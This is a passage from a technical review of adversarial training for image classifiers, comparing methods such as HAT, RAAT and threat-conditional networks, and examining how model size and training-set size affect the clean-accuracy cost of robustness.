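*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) proposes friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD once the network misclassifies the image and so needs no stored budgets. With steps of 2/255, an image that fools the network after two steps has moved by at most 4/255 from its starting point, while one that never fools it gets all ten steps. Stopping early keeps attacked images of one class from ending up deep among images of another. The attack also gets stronger automatically during training, because a better network takes more steps to fool.

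The paper reports better clean accuracy than conventional adversarial training, with competitive robust accuracy, and concludes that robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy. That conclusion goes too far, since a network can be more accurate on clean images than one trained with PGD and still be much less accurate on them than one given standard training.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) keep the usual budget but try to stop the boundary from moving further out than it needs to. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes their method, helper-based training or HAT, as TRADES with an extra term for a "helper" image:

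$$x_{\text{helper}} = x + 2\,(x_{\text{adv}} - x)$$

The helper is twice as far from the original image as the attacked image is. If the attack raises a red value from 100 to 108, the helper's value is 116. The extra term also uses a second network, trained only on clean images. If the helper's target is a different class, the boundary must pass between the attacked image and the helper, so the margin can't grow far beyond the budget. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds excessive margins in adversarially trained networks, but attributes only part of the accuracy loss to them.

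*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.19% clean and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy for HAT on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, compared with 55.39% and 24.51% for its own TRADES network. HAT therefore gains 3.80 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.76 points of robustness (calculated), which is a good trade-off.

### Weakening the attack only near the boundary

Wang and colleagues then tested how much the images near the boundary matter for robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They called an image a boundary image if the network classified it correctly but an attack at a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, could change the prediction. In further runs, they reduced the perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary images or for all the other correctly classified ones.

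Weakening the attack on boundary images hardly changed robust accuracy, but weakening it on the other images badly damaged robustness. The strength of the perturbation on boundary images also affected clean accuracy, and a suitable strength raised it.

Wang and colleagues call the first result surprising and attribute it to a "misalignment" between the input and the network's internal features. A simpler explanation is that an image the network misclassifies under a perturbation of 0.8/255 is far from robust at 8/255, so training on it at the full budget may achieve very little. Ding and colleagues' analysis of budgets larger than the margin supports this explanation.

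The resulting method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training or RAAT, trains on boundary images at 0.8/255 and on the others at 8/255. It also adds a consistency loss based on the idea that a network's internal features should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted class stays the same. The loss takes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, x₁ and x₂, and attacks each to get x₁′ and x₂′. It then asks for

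$$f\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big) \approx \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2)$$

where f gives the predicted probabilities and λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one version and 0.7 for the other, it should give 0.8 for an equal blend of the two attacked versions. The averaging comes from mixup, but here both inputs derive from the same image. Wang and colleagues prove that this loss penalises curvature in the network's output. However, the proof assumes a budget close to zero, so it says little about training at 8/255.

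They compared RAAT with PGD training, TRADES, MART (a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images) and Cons-AT. Cons-AT uses a simpler consistency loss, which encourages similar predictions on the attacked versions of two augmentations, and does not adjust the budget. RAAT++ combines RAAT with MART's loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then AutoAttack accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The budget is 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255, or about 0.5, for ℓ2.

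| Norm, dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART | Cons-AT | RAAT | RAAT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 77.93 / 46.70 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 | 79.70 / 47.50 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 82.78 / 50.89 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 | 82.80 / 52.10 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 49.83 / 25.00 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 | 53.12 / 25.32 |
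| ℓ∞, CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 56.84 / 27.97 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 | 58.30 / 28.52 |
| ℓ∞, Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 39.70 / 17.18 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 | 41.69 / 17.21 |
| ℓ∞, Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 45.57 / 21.07 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 | 47.96 / 22.12 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.76 / 66.36 | 83.99 / 65.93 | 84.09 / 66.28 | 88.76 / 67.46 | 89.17 / 67.95 | 86.54 / 67.96 |
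| ℓ2, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.00 / 39.27 | 61.25 / 40.15 | 60.08 / 39.85 | 65.14 / 39.92 | 66.12 / 40.25 | 62.43 / 40.61 |
| ℓ2, Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 59.36 / 40.90 | 57.61 / 42.33 | 56.47 / 42.22 | 61.49 / 42.59 | 61.20 / 42.63 | 57.95 / 42.35 |

RAAT has higher AutoAttack accuracy than PGD training in all nine rows and higher clean accuracy in eight, so it improves the trade-off between the two. The average gains are small, at 1.01 points of clean accuracy and 1.06 of robust accuracy (all averages here are calculated). Little of the improvement comes from the smaller budgets, since Cons-AT gains an average of 0.95 points of clean accuracy without them, and RAAT's robust accuracy is only about 0.4 points higher than Cons-AT's. However, Wang and colleagues find that each of RAAT's two parts raises both accuracies on CIFAR-10 when used alone.

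They also built RAAT on top of ReBAT with a PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, this combination reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy, 0.67 and 0.93 points more than ReBAT alone (calculated). On CIFAR-100, it reached 56.92% and 28.08%, compared with 56.13% and 27.60% for ReBAT alone. Their comparison includes the basic version of RPAT but not RPAT++. The combination's advantage over RPAT++ on CIFAR-10 is only 0.13 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 points of robust accuracy (calculated).

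### Giving boundary images more weight

Other researchers have done the opposite. GAIRAT gives images closer to the decision boundary more weight in the loss, on the grounds that they are the least robust. MAIL does the same with a different measure of closeness. Wang and colleagues collected AutoAttack results on both approaches for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, mostly from earlier papers.

| Method | Treatment of boundary images | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
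|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Same as other images | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| GAIRAT | More weight | 58.43 | 17.54 |
| MAIL | More weight | 60.74 | 22.44 |
| MMA | Smaller perturbation | 60.60 | 18.40 |
| HAT | Usual budget, limited margin | 59.19 | 23.75 |
| RAAT | Perturbation of 0.8/255 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

Only RAAT improves on PGD training in both clean accuracy and robustness. The other four gain clean accuracy but lose robustness. GAIRAT and MMA each lose about seven points of robustness, although they treat boundary images in opposite ways. The boundary-image experiment suggests that GAIRAT loses robustness because it gives more weight to boundary images and therefore less to the others, which are the ones that matter for robustness. MMA may lose it because it weakens the attack on every image with a margin below 8/255, a much larger group than the images misclassified under an attack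 of 0.8/255.

MMA also does badly under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues list an MMA-trained PreActResNet-18 with 85.50% clean and 37.20% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.58 points higher than that of their PGD-trained ResNet-18, and its robust accuracy is 9.54 points lower (both differences calculated).

These comparisons are rough because the training recipes differ. In one of Wang and colleagues' tables, MAIL has 60.74% clean and 22.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but in another, with a very similar network, it has 46.50% and 16.70%. Wang and colleagues rank the methods by the mean of the two accuracies, which is a poor guide. Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 has 75.42% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and almost no robustness, yet its mean would be 37.7, just below GAIRAT's 37.99.

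### Networks that take the threat level as an input

All these methods produce a network with one fixed trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and changing it normally means retraining. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) instead makes the setting that controls the trade-off an input to the network, so a user can adjust it after training. According to the paper, this single network matches or beats networks trained separately for each setting.

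Hou and Liu use the budget ε itself as the input. Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) converts ε into sine and cosine values, from which a small extra network computes a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features. For each training example, they draw a budget from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, attack the image at that budget and give the network that value. They choose zero more often than the others, about 43% of the time for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (calculated). The additions increase the parameter count by only 4.6%.

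For this ResNet-18, Hou and Liu report 93.85% clean accuracy with the input set to zero, and 45.16% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 with the input set to 8/255. The clean-accuracy gap would be only 1.24 points (calculated), but matching the input to each image this way requires the defender to know whether someone has altered the image, and by how much. Hou and Liu also tested mismatched settings, again with 20-step PGD.

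| Network and setting | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD at 1/255 (%) | At 2/255 (%) | At 4/255 (%) | At 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, input matches the attack | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| TCN, input 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |
| TCN, input 1/255 | 92.86 | 87.46 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 |
| TCN, input 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

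A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget has to choose a fixed setting for the network's threat-level input. With the input set to zero, an attacker who uses 8/255 reduces accuracy to 11.68%. With it set to 8/255, the clean-accuracy gap is 7.65 points rather than 1.24 (calculated). Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs to be given the threat level, and they leave cases where it is unknown to future work. A detector might estimate the level, but the attacker could then try to fool the detector.

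At the 8/255 setting, TCN still beats Hou and Liu's PGD-trained baseline by 3.37 points in clean accuracy and 2.06 points in robust accuracy (calculated). However, that baseline is weak. The ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained using TRADES with β = 1 comes within half a point of TCN on both measures, under almost the same attack.

Under AutoAttack, TCN is ahead only against attacks at 1/255, by 0.60 points with a ResNet-18 and 0.70 with a WRN-28-10 (calculated). At 8/255, its robust accuracy is 25.28% with the ResNet-18 and 24.47% with the WRN-28-10, while PGD training at that budget reaches 31.29% and 37.51%. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that TCN matches or surpasses the best fixed-budget network at every test budget.

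The large drop from PGD to AutoAttack accuracy, almost 20 points for the ResNet-18, suggests that plain PGD often misses this network's weaknesses. At the 8/255 setting, the network has 87.44% clean and 25.28% AutoAttack accuracy. Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18, trained with PGD at 4/255, does better on both, with 88.51% and 26.78%.

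## Model size and the drop

The methods so far change the training but keep the network the same. A simpler option is to train a larger network, and papers often report that this helps with the loss of accuracy. That can mean either that a larger network has higher clean accuracy after adversarial training than a smaller one, or that its gap to a standard network of the same size is smaller. Standard networks also improve with size, so the gap shrinks only if adversarially trained networks improve more.

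### Networks too small to be robust

Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust classifier needs a larger network because its decision boundary has to be more complicated. A simple curve may separate two sets of points, but the ℓ∞ adversary can move each point anywhere in a small square around it, and a curve that separates the squares has to bend much more.

They tested this on MNIST, starting with a tiny network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units, and trained each network both normally and against an adversary with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Small networks that could learn to classify digits with standard training ended up predicting the same digit for every image with PGD training. Such a network has only about 10% clean accuracy, but no attack can change its prediction.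 If it gives all ten digits equal probability, its loss is about 2.3 (calculated) on every image, whatever the adversary does. This can be lower than the worst-case loss of a small network whose predictions depend on the image.

Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version about ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracies they reported at 8/255 and the gaps calculated from them.

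| Training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Under a one-step attack (%) | Under PGD (%) | Clean-accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Narrow | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 | – |
| Standard | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 | – |
| One-step attack | Narrow | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| One-step attack | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| PGD | Narrow | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 13.3 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 7.9 |

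Widening the network adds 7.9 points of clean accuracy after PGD training but only 2.5 after standard training, so the clean-accuracy gap between the two shrinks by 5.4 points. Robust accuracy also rises, by 2.1 points.

The training losses suggest why. The narrow network's average loss on its PGD training images was 1.11, which corresponds to a probability of about 33% for the correct class. The wide network's was 0.0218, or about 98% (I calculated both probabilities from the losses). The conference version of the paper, Madry (2018), reports that the wide network classified every attacked training image correctly. So the narrow network was too small to fit the attacked images, while the wide one fitted them and lost its 7.9 points on new images. Further widening would probably help less.

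The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* draws the general lesson that adversarial training needs a high-capacity model. That is a fair reading of the MNIST result, but it doesn't cover how the gap changes once a network is large enough to fit its training data.

Mądry and colleagues also found that size alone, without adversarial training, made networks more resistant to one-step attacks, but some of this resistance may reflect flaws in the attacks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) tested standard CIFAR-10 networks with a one-step attack at 4/255. A 28-layer Wide ResNet with 91.65% clean accuracy had 21.90% accuracy under attack, and a simple six-layer network with 84.75% clean accuracy had 19.50%. Correcting the attack for vanishing losses and for functions with unreliable gradients lowered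 these figures to 5.94% and 8.74%, which put the smaller network ahead. On SVHN, however, the Wide ResNet stayed ahead of a simple network after the same corrections.

### The matched gap at two sizes

Hou and Liu's budget sweeps give matched gaps on three datasets for a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, and a WRN-28-10, with about 36 million. Each cell shows the ResNet-18 figure, then the WRN-28-10 figure. All gaps are calculated.

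| Dataset | Gap at 1/255 (points) | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, trained and tested at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.00 → 0.70 | 3.98 → 2.15 | 6.58 → 4.46 | 11.02 → 8.97 | 43.10 → 45.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.59 → 3.84 | 9.31 → 6.95 | 14.34 → 11.20 | 19.80 → 18.14 | 20.10 → 22.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.17 → 0.76 | 2.23 → 2.34 | 4.96 → 5.41 | 8.90 → 10.02 | 36.76 → 39.61 |

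After adversarial training at 8/255, the larger network's clean accuracy is higher than the smaller one's by 2.33 points on CIFAR-10, 4.62 on CIFAR-100 and 8.32 on Tiny-ImageNet. After standard training, the differences are 0.28, 2.96 and 9.44 points (all calculated). The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training is therefore smaller for the larger network on the two CIFAR datasets but bigger on Tiny-ImageNet, even though model size improves the adversarially trained network most there.

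A ceiling effect probably explains much of this pattern. Standard networks already reach 95% on CIFAR-10 and have little left to gain, so almost any improvement in the robust network reduces the gap. On Tiny-ImageNet, the standard network can also improve substantially. The loss there, as a share of the standard network's accuracy, is nearly the same for the ResNet-18 (14.7%) and the WRN-28-10 (14.3%) (calculated).

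Two sizes can't show whether the gap keeps shrinking, levels off or starts growing again. The two networks also differ in depth and design as well as width, so the ResNet-18 isn't just a scaled-down WRN-28-10. The gap changes in the same direction at all four budgets on each dataset, which is somewhat reassuring. But the four gaps in each row share the same two standard networks, so an unusually good or bad standard run would shift all four together.

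Balaji and colleagues independently trained matched pairs for their instance-adaptive method. On CIFAR-10, the gap falls from 11.01 points with a ResNet-18 to 8.65 with a WRN-32-10, while accuracy under 1,000-step PGD rises from 42.36% to 44.84%. On CIFAR-100, the gap rises slightly, from 19.77 to 20.33 points, and robust accuracy rises from 19.91% to 25.49% (gaps calculated). The CIFAR-10 gap shrinks with size in all three studies, but the evidence for CIFAR-100 is mixed.

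All of these networks are convolutional, and the results may not carry over to vision transformers. Recent ImageNet transformers have smaller gaps, but their designs, training recipes and often their data changed along with their size, so these gaps don't show whether size has the same effect in transformers.

### Deeper and wider networks

Gowal and colleagues trained twelve Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, varying depth and width separately. As in their comparison of training radii, they trained with and without 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images and tested with the same combination of attacks at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent.

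| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 | Width 10, extra images | Width 15, extra images | Width 20, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 86.91 / 51.79 | 86.87 / 51.78 | 90.93 / 58.41 | 91.71 / 59.81 | 91.63 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 86.42 / 51.18 | 86.40 / 51.12 | 87.32 / 52.91 | 91.45 / 58.52 | 91.84 / 59.61 | 92.14 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 86.27 / 51.89 | 86.94 / 52.18 | 86.62 / 53.19 | 91.47 / 59.47 | 91.66 / 60.44 | 91.98 / 60.97 |
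| 46 | 85.98 / 52.02 | 86.73 / 52.74 | 87.22 / 53.24 | 91.71 / 59.40 | 91.78 / 60.56 | 92.08 / 61.14 |

Gowal and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy improves with size, but the improvement is small. On the original data, eleven of the twelve networks lie between 85.98% and 87.32%, a range barely larger than the ±1.20 points by which repeated runs of the smallest network varied. Averaged over the four depths, clean accuracy rises from 85.88% at width 10 to 86.75% at width 15 and 87.01% at width 20. Increasing depth from 28 to 34 layers raises average clean accuracy by half a point, and further depth does not raise it, although robust accuracy continues to rise (all averages are calculated from the individual results).

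With the extra images, repeated runs vary less and the pattern is clearer. Going from the smallest network to the largest adds 1.15 points of clean accuracy and 2.73 points of robust accuracy (calculated). For networks of this size, further growth therefore improves robustness more than clean accuracy.

An improved training recipe combines TRADES, weight averaging and a smoother activation function. With this recipe and no extra images, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters reached 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.20% AutoAttack accuracy. A WRN-34-20 with 186 million parameters reached 85.64% and 56.86%, so the larger network was slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images.

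Xie and Yuille scaled a ResNet to 638 layers on ImageNet and found that robust accuracy kept improving at depths where standard training gains very little from more layers. Gowal and colleagues describe this study as the most systematic one of depth. The gain in robust accuracy doesn't establish that the clean-accuracy gap closes.

Gowal and colleagues' size comparison also includes no standard networks. A standard WRN-28-10 scores about 95% to 96%, and if larger standard networks gain only a few tenths of a point, the gap for the networks with extra images would shrink by somewhat less than the 1.15 points. Training the twelve missing standard networks would show how much the gap changes, and it would take less computation than the adversarial half of the experiment. According to Madry, adversarial training with k PGD steps takes k + 1 times as long as standard training, or eleven times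 as long with ten steps.

### Wider networks need a stronger penalty

Comparisons between model sizes usually hold the training settings fixed, which can be unfair to the larger network. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for the TRADES weight β. Like TRADES, it separates correct predictions from stable ones. It measures perturbation stability as the share of images whose predicted class, right or wrong, stays the same everywhere within the perturbation budget.

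The experiments used 34-layer Wide ResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and stability under the same attack, all in per cent.

| β | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 / 47.81 / 69.33 | 84.44 / 54.45 / 68.27 | 84.90 / 54.18 / 67.25 |
| 9 | 73.78 / 48.01 / 71.92 | 82.77 / 55.34 / 70.66 | 84.13 / 55.29 / 69.08 |
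| 12 | 72.29 / 47.87 / 73.33 | 81.59 / 55.61 / 72.00 | 83.59 / 55.98 / 70.18 |
| 18 | 70.13 / 47.02 / 74.63 | 79.97 / 55.43 / 73.77 | 82.21 / 56.43 / 72.04 |

The β that gives the highest robust accuracy grows with network width, from 9 to 12 to 18. When each network uses its best β, going from width 5 to width 10 raises clean accuracy by 0.62 points and robust accuracy by 0.82 points. At the usual β = 6, the same change raises clean accuracy by only 0.46 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.27 points (all differences calculated).

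The wider network has a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and β determines how much of that advantage goes to each. At β = 9, widths 5 and 10 have nearly the same robust accuracy, but the wider network has 1.36 points more clean accuracy. At width 10, raising β from 6 to 18 increases robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.69 points (calculated). Tuning a large network only for robust accuracy therefore gives up some of its potential gain in clean accuracy.

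Searching for β on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues tune it on a thin one and record the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness penalty. When they train a wider network, they keep adjusting β to hold that ratio steady. For width 10, this gave β = 16.43 and took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for a manual search. The resulting network had 54.73% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size, but they don't report the clean accuracies alongside these figures.

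Wu and colleagues take the lower stability of wide networks at a fixed β as a sign that width makes networks more vulnerable. But stability is an odd measure of vulnerability, since the MNIST networks that predict the same digit for every image are perfectly stable. Part of the thin network's higher stability may come from images it consistently misclassifies.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. For a fully connected network with H layers of m units each, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), and conclude that wider networks are more sensitive. But the gradient need not grow with width just because its upper limit does. The proof also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values and that the ℓ2 budget is smaller than a constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. With 34 layers, H⁶ alone is about 1.5 billion (calculated).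 Their measurements are better evidence, since the largest gradients they found during TRADES training on CIFAR-10 were larger in wider networks.

### How many parameters robustness needs

A much more general result points the other way. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each with d input values. They prove that if the model fits the labels better than the noise in them should allow, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

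$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves in the ℓ2 norm. About n parameters can be enough to fit the data, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The argument rests on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L differs noticeably from its average with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²). To fit noisy labels, it must differ noticeably on a large share of the n examples at once, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². L must therefore be at least about √(nd/p).

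The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, as Gaussian data do, or come from a mixture of such distributions. It also assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's parameters are limited in size, and that its output changes smoothly with them.

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. The square root in the bound is about 2.1 for a WRN-28-10 and 0.8 for a WRN-70-16 (calculated), but the bound's constants are unknown, so we can't tell which network is large enough. For MNIST, nd is about 47 million, yet Bubeck and Sellke note that robust accuracy in Mądry and colleagues' plot jumps from roughly 10% to 90% at only about 200,000 parameters. Images probably vary in far fewer independent directions than they have pixels, which would lower the requirement.

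The law gives a necessary condition, so it doesn't guarantee that training a large enough network will find a smooth solution. It also doesn't directly predict clean accuracy on new images. The bound applies only to networks that fit the noisy labels, which Sanyal and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did only partly.

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, show that an adversarially trained network with many more parameters than it needs can have a higher error under attack on new data than a smaller one. They study regression with two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. For these networks, they derive an exact formula for the error under attack as the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of parameters grow in proportion.

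The two results are compatible. In Hassani and Javanmard's setting, p grows in proportion to n, so it stays far below the nd parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires for a smooth fit. Their networks have enough parameters to fit the data, but not smoothly, and the fixed first layer can't learn more robust features. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* reaches a related conclusion for linear regression, where, as Wu and colleagues summarise it, the trade-off comes from having too many parameters and too little data.

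In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 53.24% on the original data as the networks grew. It should have fallen if the same harm affected deep networks at the sizes now in use, although even the smallest network had about 700 parameters per training image (calculated).

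## More labelled data

If the loss of accuracy comes partly from training very flexible networks on too few images, more labelled images should reduce it. Researchers test this by training networks with standard and adversarial training on subsets of a dataset, then measuring how the gap in clean accuracy between them changes as the subsets grow. The two main experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other, since the gap opens up with more data in one and narrows in the other.

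### Training on subsets

Tsipras and colleagues trained models on subsets of the datasets and found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy only when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST. They plot these results as curves and give exact accuracies only for the full datasets.

Their remark about linear classifiers suggests why adversarial training does well with few images. In a small sample, a useless pixel can look predictive by chance. If you toss a fair coin N times, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N. A useless black-or-white pixel therefore shows a correlation with the label of about 0.1 in 100 images, but only 0.01 in 10,000 (calculated). Standard training gives weight to such pixels, while adversarial training tends to ignore any pixel whose correlation is below the budget. Much of what it ignores in 100 images is noise, but in 10,000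 images more of the weak correlations are real, so ignoring them lowers accuracy.

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a WRN-40-2, a much narrower network than WRN-28-10, on seven subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,250 images to all 50,000. They used perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255 and trained for 200 epochs, long enough for every network to classify all its clean training images correctly. Most of the adversarially trained networks also classified more than 98% of the attacked training images correctly. The gap in clean test accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and they expect it to close with enough images.

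Their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reports accuracies for the same architecture on the full dataset, averaged over two runs. Training here gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against 40-step PGD with five restarts, using the same perturbation budget as in training.

| Budget | Standard training, clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial training, robust accuracy (%) | Clean-accuracy gap (points, calculated) |
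|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63 | 94.15 | 85.59 | 0.48 |
| 2/255 | 94.63 | 92.69 | 77.87 | 1.94 |

The two experiments probably cover different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues report that with only 100 images, a five-hundredth of the data, the adversarially trained network can be slightly more accurate than the standard one, as Tsipras and colleagues found. They left such small subsets out of their plots because test accuracy was so low. On CIFAR-10, then, adversarial training seems to raise clean accuracy slightly on the smallest training sets and to start lowering it somewhere before 1,250 images. The gap then seems to narrow from 1,250 to 50,000 images.

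Tsipras and colleagues also trained a network on the full dataset, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. At 2/255 it had 90.13% clean and 69.10% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 2.07 points below that of its standard counterpart (calculated), almost the same as the 1.94-point gap in the table, although the network is smaller and less accurate.

It is less certain that the gap would close completely, since the gap in percentage points can shrink simply because both networks make fewer errors. At 2/255, the adversarially trained network has a clean error of 7.31% and the standard one 5.37%, so it makes 36% more errors (calculated). If that ratio stayed constant as more data lowered both error rates, the gap in points would keep narrowing, but adversarial training would still cause 36% more errors.

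These budgets are also well below the usual 8/255. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* explains that the network was too small to fit attacked images at budgets above 2/255. More images are unlikely to help much when a network can't fit the ones it already has, so seeing the effect of data at a larger budget may require a larger network.

### How correctly labelled points can raise the error

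It may seem odd that training on perturbed images with correct labels can make a model worse on clean ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows how this happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from three inputs:

$$y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the true coefficients are (4, 0, 4). The training set has one point, (0, 0, 1), whose value is 4. Many sets of coefficients fit this point. The minimum-norm rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 4).

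We now add the point (1, 1, 0). Its true value is also 4, so it can represent a perturbed version of the first point that keeps the same label, although the change is far larger than a real adversary could make. The model must now also satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 4. Splitting the 4 equally gives the smallest sum of squares, so the solution is (2, 2, 4). The error in the first coefficient falls from 4 to 2, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 2.

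Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in new data. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and have variances λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the expected squared error is

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1 - 4)^2 + \lambda_2(\hat\theta_2 - 0)^2$$

Both fits get the third coefficient right, so it adds nothing to the error. The extra point lowers the error from 16 to 8 if the first two inputs both have variance 1, but raises it from 16 to 44 if the second has variance 10 instead. For these coefficients, the extra point increases the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

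The harm comes entirely from the rule for choosing among the many models that fit the two training points. The labels and the optimiser are sound, and the available models include the true coefficients, which fit both points perfectly and would make no errors on new data. Once the training points span all three directions, as they would with a third point such as (1, 0, 0), they determine every coefficient and the error drops to zero. The finite-sample account therefore predicts that the gap closes with more data.

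Raghunathan and colleagues give a second example that is closer to adversarial training. The true function of a single number is a staircase that is flat around each whole number. Nearly all the data lie exactly on whole numbers, where a straight line fits them well, and standard training on a few points finds roughly that line. Adversarial training also requires the same answer slightly to the left and right of each training point, so the curve has to form steps there, and it ends up far from the staircase where there is no data. With 40 samples, the adversarially trained curve had a much larger test error than the standard curve, but with 25,000 it was close to the staircase and had a lower test error.

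They also tried a true function that is flat everywhere, so that the robust answer is also the simplest one. Adversarial training then did better than standard training at every sample size. They found the same pattern on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with training sets of 120 to 60,000 digits. The adversarially trained network had lower clean error, most clearly on small subsets, and the two networks' errors converged as the data grew. When trained on the full set, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 91%.

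The MNIST result contradicts Tsipras and colleagues, whose network lost 1.94 points of clean accuracy at the same perturbation budget. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this loss to the network's initial weights. With a different initialisation, adversarial training converged faster and the loss disappeared, while standard training hardly changed. Other figures from Tsipras and colleagues support this explanation. When they trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked digits, clean accuracy was 99.17%, 0.14 points below standard training (calculated), and robust accuracy was 89.51%, compared with 89.92% when they trained on attacked digits alone. The MNIST loss therefore looks like a training failure, and it is poor evidence that more data makes adversarial training reduce clean accuracy.

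### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many examples a classifier needs to become robust in the first place. Their main model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs with d values:

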